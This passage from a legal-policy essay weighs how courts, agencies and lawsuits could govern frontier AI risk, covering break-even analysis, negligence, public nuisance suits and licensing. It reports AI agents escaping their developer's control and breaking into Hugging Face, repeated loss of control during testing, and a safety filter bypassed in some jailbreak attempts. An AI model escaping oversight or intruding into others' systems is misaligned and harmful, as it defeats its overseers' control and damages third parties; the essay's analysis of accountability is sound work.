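An AI agency that assumed a 10% reduction would face the same questions. The effect of an audit is less obvious than that of removing a window cord, because an auditor may miss a dangerous ability or a thief may steal the model after it passes.

The agency would do better to support each step separately. It could report how often pre-release tests have found serious problems, how often developers then fixed them, and how often outsiders found something the developer had missed. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire under the White House Accord could supply some of this evidence. Those audits would also change the baseline. If companies already pay for good audits voluntarily, a binding rule adds fewer costs and benefits, and the agency has to adjust its estimates of both.

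This evidence might still not satisfy a judge who wanted an example of past harm, as in the merger case. The agency's best answer would be to cite a near miss, such as a dangerous flaw that an outside tester caught just before release.

### Harms without a price

The $1 trillion covers deaths and property damage. It leaves out harms that are much harder to price, such as a loss of political freedom or of human control over important decisions. Agencies often leave effects unpriced. Of 30 major rules the White House reviewed in fiscal 2023, not counting those that mainly transfer money, 36.7% did not quantify either costs or benefits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

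In *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty* (2016), Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, law professors at the University of Chicago, object to agencies leaving some benefits unquantified. They find this puzzling because agencies must weigh costs against benefits. They warn that an agency may use unquantified benefits to justify a rule that would fail a proper cost-benefit test. An agency may also reject a good rule because its main benefit has not been quantified.

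Sunstein is more willing to accept gaps, and recommends break-even analysis for them. He considers it most useful when the agency can put a lower or upper limit on the missing value, or compare it with something that agencies have already valued. In the AI example, suppose the evidence supports a reduction of only 0.03 points a year. The priced benefits are then $300 million, $100 million less than the cost. To approve the rule, the agency has to conclude that the unpriced harms make the catastrophe at least a third worse than $1 trillion. That claim is easier to debate sensibly than a general statement that freedom is priceless.

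A court would probably accept the claim if the agency explained it and had priced everything it reasonably could, which the EPA had not done in the 1991 asbestos case.

### Can a small probability justify anything?

Critics can object that break-even analysis justifies too many rules. If the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, close to the world's annual output, the rule breaks even if it cuts the yearly risk by 1 in 250,000. No test or study could detect a reduction that small. The agency could use the same reasoning to justify a rule costing ten times as much, or a rule against almost anything that someone could link to a global catastrophe.

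A developer could make the same kind of argument against the rule by claiming a small chance that the delay holds back a medical discovery worth $1 trillion. If that chance is 0.04% a year, it adds $400 million to the rule's annual cost and doubles the break-even point. An agency that relies on a tiny, unsupported probability of disaster has no principled reason to reject a similar estimate of lost benefits.

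The objection is correct about break-even analysis on its own, which gives a threshold but no evidence that a rule reaches it. The objection is weaker when the threshold is high enough for evidence to matter. If the audit rule removes a tenth of the risk, the agency has to defend an estimate that the yearly risk is at least 0.4%, or about 1 in 250. Experts can disagree about whether the risk is that high, and they can raise or lower their estimates based on test results and near misses.

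Comparing the rule with a cheaper one also helps. Suppose testing without an outside audit would cost $100 million a year less. The audit then has to lower the risk by a further 0.01 points to justify its cost, however large the total risk is. If the agency has no evidence that auditors catch what developers miss, it should require only the tests.

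## What the public can challenge when an AI system is deployed

An agency that wrote the testing rule in the last section would have to explain every important number in it. But a developer can skip the tests and release its model without explaining why, because no federal statute requires a company to get permission first. Since no official has decided that the model is safe enough, a court has no decision, record or reasoning to review.

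The Administrative Procedure Act covers federal agencies, not AI companies. The Act lets a court order an agency to act, but in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004) the Supreme Court limited such orders to specific steps that the law requires. No law requires an agency to approve a frontier model.

Agencies are also largely free not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for executions. The agency declined, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review that kind of decision. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) mentions that the FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers. If the FTC closed that investigation without acting, consumers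 normally could not challenge the decision.

People can still petition an agency for a rule. One such petition led to limits on greenhouse gases from cars, but it took 11 years. Otherwise, people have to sue the developer.

### Negligence and defective products

Someone injured by an AI system can sue its developer for negligence. The plaintiff must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it failed to take a reasonable precaution, and that this failure caused the injury.

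Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable precaution as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor while its attendant was ashore. A defendant is negligent if the burden of the precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, multiplied by the loss, L. Suppose that watching test agents around the clock costs $2 million a year and removes a 1% chance of a break-in that would do $500 million of damage. P times L is $5 million, which is more than B, so a developer that doesn't watch them is negligent. By the same arithmetic, an agency doing a break-even analysis would find the monitoring worth its cost if it removes at least a 0.4% chance of a break-in. But in a negligence suit the plaintiff has to supply the evidence, and juries usually hear a general question about reasonable care instead of a formula.

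Negligence law works best when an accident has already injured an identifiable person, and less well for harms an AI system might spread across an economy. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a gas leak drove thousands of residents from their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The California Supreme Court held that the businesses could not recover in negligence for purely financial losses. A shop that lost a week's sales because an AI agent disabled a payment network might also recover nothing.

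Another problem is that no company could pay for a catastrophe. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). A developer that can pay at most $100 billion loses the same amount in a $1 trillion disaster as in a $100 billion one, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent the larger one.

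Plaintiffs can have an easier time under product liability law. In most states, the plaintiff generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the injury, but California sometimes reverses the burden. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man was hurt while operating a loader on sloping ground. The state's supreme court held that once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under this rule, if an AI agent deleted a hospital's records and a patient received the wrong drug as a result, the developer might have to prove that the benefits of letting the agent delete files without approval outweighed the risks.

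This is the closest ordinary law comes to an economic-analysis requirement for AI companies, but it applies only after an injury and only if the system counts as a product. Courts have long doubted that software is a product. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother bring product claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide, but only to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its chatbots expressed.

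### Unfair practices and public nuisances

California's Unfair Competition Law bans business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. The state's appeals courts disagree about how to judge unfairness to consumers. Some weigh the harm a practice does against its usefulness. Others use the FTC's test, under which a practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. A third group of courts asks whether the practice offends a policy in a statute, regulation or constitution, which requires no weighing of harms and benefits.

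A judge decides these cases without a jury. Private plaintiffs can win an injunction or get their own money back, but they cannot win damages.

Courts make a similar comparison under public nuisance law, asking whether the harm outweighs the social value of what the defendant is doing. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as clean air or a passable road. Under both laws, a plaintiff can seek a court order before the worst harm happens. In November 2026, two groups of plaintiffs tried to use these laws against AI developers.

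### A request to freeze frontier AI

Public Citizen, which had sued over tires and truck drivers' hours, and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco on November 12. According to Bot Mutiny, the nonprofits claim it is unlawful to let AI systems improve themselves, to build AI that matches or exceeds humans, or to release systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control. They also call this conduct a public nuisance.

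In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the nonprofits want a court to stop the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best ones on the day of the filing. They also want the court to bar AI systems from conducting or directing research into more capable AI.

Much of their evidence comes from the companies. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Such a statement would help an agency defend a safety rule against a challenge from the firm that made it. But Amodei's figure covers AI as a whole, so it does not measure how much one company's next model adds to the danger, or how much of that danger a freeze on five developers would remove.

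The first obstacle is standing. Since 2004, a private plaintiff under the Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from AI (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court held that diverting resources can be enough if the organization was responding to a practice that threatened its mission and does not count the cost of the lawsuit itself. The US Supreme Court rejected much the same theory a year later, in the mifepristone case. A federal court would probably have denied the nonprofits standing, but they have a chance in state court.

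The companies can also argue that this is a job for legislators. California's legislature chose to require disclosure in SB 53 and did not stop developers from building better models. State judges have sometimes refused to decide unfair-competition claims that would have turned them into regulators. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), for instance, a court declined to police staffing levels in nursing homes and left that to the health department. The nonprofits can reasonably answer that no department does the equivalent job for AI models.

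Plaintiffs seeking a freeze on more capable AI would still have to persuade a judge that the harm outweighs the usefulness of building it. If a freeze cost the country $200 billion a year, an invented figure, it would have to lower the yearly chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by 20 percentage points to break even. For a $100 trillion catastrophe, it would have to lower the chance by only 0.2 points. The result depends almost entirely on how bad and how likely the catastrophe would be, which is also where an agency's analysis would be weakest. An order would not stop developers outside the case, and to enforce it the judge would have to decide, for example, whether a model that is better at programming but worse at biology is "more capable".

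Hetzscholdt thinks the nonprofits have strong evidence of safety problems but will find it considerably harder to justify this particular injunction. He adds that they tend to assume a model can't be controlled if it isn't fully understood, although people manage the risks of many things they can't fully predict, such as medicines. That criticism is fair, but the comparison with medicines also counts against the companies, because a drugmaker has to show a regulator that it has managed the risks before it sells a drug.

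The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny found no ruling and no response from any defendant. It also mentioned a separate suit alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google illegally agreed to slow AI development. Companies that slow development together to avoid the first kind of lawsuit could therefore be sued for agreeing to do so.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI four days after the nonprofits did. His case is narrower and looks stronger. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on how OpenAI tests its models. It alleges that the company removed safeguards from experimental models, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed signs in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face that agents had escaped. The attack lasted about two and a half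 days, and OpenAI learned of it from Hugging Face. According to the state, the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

Bonta makes two kinds of claim. The first is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, and deciding this involves weighing harm against usefulness. The second is that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict controls it did not have. A judge can decide the second claim by comparing the company's promises with its conduct, without estimating how likely a catastrophe is or what AI is worth. The state does not need to show that it lost money.

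*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He also pointed to the safeguards and reports that followed the attack. The fact that other labs share the problem is a weak legal defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand's court held two tugs unseaworthy because they lacked working radios that would have warned them of a storm, although few tugs carried such radios. Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution. The safeguards and reports are more useful to OpenAI, because a judge deciding on an injunction will ask whether the danger continues.

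Bonta wants an injunction requiring OpenAI to change its practices, and wants the company to give up any profits from the risky ones. The law also allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 for each violation. The maximum would be far higher if the court counted every misled customer, but if it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the maximum would be $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The injunction is therefore likely to matter more than the penalties, unless Congress acts first. A comprehensive AI bill supported by OpenAI and Anthropic is still before Congress (Barmann 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*).

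Other states are further along. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Two weeks later, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop the company from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). Eight more states sued in October, seeking to bar OpenAI from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

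Florida's request was still pending in mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). But after Florida filed it, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The company was also under pressure from others by then, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason for the pause.

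### Who has to prove what

A developer attacking a federal testing rule would have an easier task than any of these plaintiffs:

| | A developer challenges a testing rule | The public sues over a model |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to give reasons in advance | The agency | Nobody |
| What the challenger must show | A serious gap or error in the agency's reasons | Usually an injury or a threat of one, wrongful conduct, and a link between them |
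| When the challenger can sue | Once the rule is final, often before paying to comply | Usually after an injury |
| Usual result of winning | The court cancels the rule for everyone | Money for the plaintiff, or an order against one company |

Suppose that experts split evenly over whether outside audits prevent accidents. In *Business Roundtable*, the court found mixed evidence too weak to support the SEC's rule, and in the merger case the judge required the FTC to prove its rule's benefits. A court that followed those rulings could strike down a rule requiring audits. If an injured person then sued a developer for not having an audit, and the jury thought it equally likely that an audit would or would not have prevented the injury, the developer would win, because a plaintiff must show that a claim is more likely true than not. A more deferential court would uphold the audit rule, but evenly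 balanced evidence always favors the defendant in an ordinary negligence case.

Members of the public who sue an AI company have some advantages over a firm challenging a safety rule. Judges owe the AI company none of the deference they give to an agency's expertise. Plaintiffs can also demand internal emails and test results and question engineers under oath, while a firm challenging a rule is mostly limited to the agency's record. These rights are valuable when the developer knows far more about the danger than anyone else, but using them can be slow. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages.

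### San Francisco and the driverless taxis

The public's position changes when a company needs a permit. In California, a driverless taxi service needs one permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles, which judges whether the cars drive safely, and another from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates paid rides. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to let Waymo and Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

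The city had objected, and wanted the service to grow in stages, with more data at each one. Its fire department had counted 55 incidents that year in which driverless cars got in the way of emergency work, for example by stopping in front of fire engines. The commission had to answer the objection in a written decision. It found that the companies had met the conditions it set in 2020, and it left the main responsibility for the cars' driving to the DMV.

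San Francisco had to ask the commission to reconsider before it could go to court. The commission refused in Waymo's case, and in December 2023 the city asked a state appeals court to review the approval. The city argued that the commission had ignored evidence of danger and had approved the expansion before collecting the data it needed. Firms challenge safety rules with the same kind of argument, that an agency's decision was not properly reasoned. The city could argue this only because an agency had made a decision. The challenge did not overturn the approval, and Waymo kept its permit and continued to expand.

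The city's right to sue achieved little, but the DMV's power to withdraw permission took Cruise's driverless cars off the road. On October 2, 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi, which hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. By contrast, almost four months passed between OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit, and the state still has to prove its case before a judge will order anything.

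### Making the developer prove safety

Licensing goes further than a lawsuit because it settles who wins when the evidence is unclear. A drugmaker must show the FDA that a new drug is safe and effective. If the drugmaker cannot, the FDA must refuse approval, even if nobody can show that the drug is dangerous.

*FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025) shows how well the courts protect such a refusal. A 2009 law requires the FDA to reject a new tobacco product unless the maker shows that selling it would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health". The FDA refused to let two companies sell dessert- and candy-flavored e-cigarette liquids because the companies had not shown that these flavors helped smokers quit enough to justify the risk of attracting teenagers. The companies argued that the agency had changed its demands after they applied, and the Fifth Circuit agreed.

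The Supreme Court unanimously set aside that ruling. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that the FDA's refusals were close enough to what its guidance had led the companies to expect. The Court sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether it mattered that the FDA had called the companies' marketing plans important but then failed to look at them.

The FDA did not have to prove that flavored liquids do more harm than good, though an agency that banned the same products by rule would have had to defend much more. If an AI regulator had similar powers, uncertainty about a model's abilities would count against release. A developer could not get a license by pointing out that no AI catastrophe has happened yet, even though the lack of a past example defeated the FTC's rule in the merger case.

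Under this arrangement, a regulator will sometimes keep useful products off the market. People who would have benefited from a medicine or an AI model that was never released don't know what they missed, and they can't easily sue over it. Officials also have a reason to be too cautious, because the public blames them more readily for approving a product that causes a disaster than for delaying a useful one.

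Licensing can also take away an injured person's right to sue. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a catheter burst in a patient's artery, and the Supreme Court held that the FDA's approval of the device barred state-law claims that the device should have been safer. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed a state-law claim by a musician who had lost part of her arm after a drug injection, because Congress had written no similar bar for drugs. An AI licensing law could include such a bar or leave it out.

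### One approval and one refusal

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Suppose a federal regulator had to accept one before a developer could release a model. The developer argues that its model cannot help a beginner make a dangerous virus, because a filter blocks such requests. Testers tried 1,000 times to get past the filter and succeeded four times. The developer adds that all four answers contained serious mistakes.

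If the regulator approves the model, a safety group can argue that the regulator never explained why four failures were acceptable, or that it didn't consider what a determined person could do with 100,000 attempts. At the same success rate, that person would get about 400 answers. Being able to make these arguments is a real gain for the public, which today has no such explanation to challenge. But the group still needs standing, and it must overcome judicial deference, which protects approvals as much as refusals. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. NRDC* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's assumption that stored nuclear waste would never leak. The Court held that judges should defer most when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science.

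Even a successful challenge may come too late, because the model would normally stay on the market during the case and the developer might have replaced it twice by the end. If the developer had let people download the model's weights, no court order could retrieve the copies.

If the regulator refuses approval instead, the developer clearly has standing to sue. It can argue that the regulator ignored the mistakes in the four answers, or that the regulator had approved a rival's model whose filter failed six times. The regulator might lose on the second argument, because agencies have to treat similar cases alike or explain why they don't. But the model stays off the market during the case, and a court would usually order only a new decision. If the model would earn $50 million a month and the case takes 18 months, the developer loses $900 million in earnings even if it wins. Improving the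 filter and reapplying might take two months and cost $100 million in lost earnings. Most developers would fix the filter, and a similar tradeoff may be part of why drugmakers rarely sue over refusals.

So the developer would still find it easier to get into court, but it would gain less from suing. Its main advantage would come from dealing with the regulator before any decision. It would supply the evidence, choose how to present it and meet the same officials for every new model, while a safety group might see the safety case only after the approval, if at all. Wagner's study of air-pollution rules found that industry had the same kind of early advantage. An AI licensing law could reduce this imbalance by requiring the regulator to publish the safety case and take comments on it. That would delay every release, including those of models that turn out to be harmless, and parts of the safety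 case might be too dangerous to publish.

Congress can also give one side easier access to the courts. The 2009 tobacco law gives people a special route to an appeals court when the FDA refuses a product, but not when it approves one. In another 2025 case, *FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor*, the Supreme Court held that shops wanting to sell a refused product can use this route too. A manufacturer in North Carolina could therefore sue in the Fifth Circuit by joining with shops in the South. An AI law that opened the same route to opponents of an approval would be fairer, although those opponents would still need to show a concrete injury.

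### Protecting rules from weak challenges

Congress could leave models unlicensed and instead make safety rules harder to overturn. For example, it could forbid the agency to consider cost, as the Clean Air Act does for soot limits. A developer then could not challenge a rule over an error in the cost estimate. But a rule that cost $50 billion a year and removed a trivial risk might also survive, and only Congress could correct it.

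Congress could also require an economic analysis but stop courts from judging its quality, as it did for the FTC. The Unfunded Mandates Reform Act of 1995 takes a milder approach, requiring a written statement of costs and benefits for many expensive rules. If an agency fails to write one, a court can order it to do so but cannot cancel the rule for that reason. If the FTC Act had worked this way, the click-to-cancel rule could have stayed in force while the agency wrote the missing analysis.

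Barring court review of the economic analysis would leave some real mistakes uncorrected. The product safety commission, for example, could have kept estimating the cost of custom blinds from the prices of cheap ones. The public would also lose protection, because agencies use bad analysis to justify repeals too. A bar would have made the methane repeal harder to challenge. Applying the bar only to new safety rules would leave repeals open to challenge, though opponents would call it one-sided, with some reason.

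As a narrower change, Congress could make remand without vacatur the normal remedy when a court finds a fault that the agency can probably repair. Under the testing rule from the last section, developers would go on paying $300 million a year for tests and audits during the repair. If it took 18 months, they would pay $450 million under a rule the agency had not yet properly justified, and they could not get the money back if the agency gave up. The agency would also have little reason to hurry if it kept its rule whatever happened. A deadline would help; for example, the rule could lapse after a year unless the agency had issued a better explanation.

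The same remedy would hurt the public in a licensing case. If a court found that a regulator had approved a dangerous model without good reasons but left the approval in place, people would stay exposed to the model while the regulator revised its reasoning. A sensible law might leave faulty rules in force but suspend faulty approvals. That choice reflects a judgment that an AI accident would be worse than lost sales. The judgment is more plausible for a model that can help make weapons than for one that schedules meetings.

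### Letting the public enforce the law

Several environmental laws allow citizen suits, in which private individuals can sue a company that breaks a legal limit. The plaintiff does not have to weigh costs and benefits, because Congress or an agency has already set the limit. SB 53 has no such provision. Only California's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a developer broke its published safety plan and the attorney general did nothing, the developer's users could not enforce the law themselves.

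Congress cannot solve the standing problem just by creating a right to sue. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible terrorists. The Supreme Court held that more than 6,000 of them could not sue in federal court because the bureau had not sent their reports to any business, so they had suffered no concrete harm. Someone worried about a skipped safety test would face a similar difficulty. State courts do not have to follow this rule, so a state citizen-suit law could reach further than a federal one.

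California gives the public a generous right to sue under Proposition 65, which voters passed in 1986. Private people can sue companies that expose the public to listed chemicals without a warning, and they keep a quarter of any penalty. The company has to prove that the exposure poses no significant risk. The law has pushed some manufacturers to remove dangerous chemicals. It has also made quick settlements a steady business, and many companies post warnings they may not need because a sign costs less than proving the exposure is safe. An AI law with the same incentives could lead companies to add many warnings that people ignore.

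The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA) comes closest to giving the public the equivalent of a firm's right to challenge a rule. Anyone can petition the EPA to regulate a chemical. If the agency refuses or does not answer within 90 days, the petitioner can ask a federal judge to decide the question afresh, with witnesses and new evidence and without deferring to the EPA.

Opponents of fluoride in drinking water used this procedure after the EPA rejected their 2016 petition. After two trials, a federal judge in California ruled in September 2024 that fluoridation at the usual level posed an unreasonable risk of lowering children's IQ. The judge ordered the EPA to respond but could not choose the remedy, and the agency appealed. Many public health experts think the usual level is safe. A similar procedure for AI would let the public force a decision about a dangerous model, but a judge with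 no scientific training would have to choose between disagreeing experts. The process could also be slow, since the fluoride petitioners waited almost eight years for their ruling.
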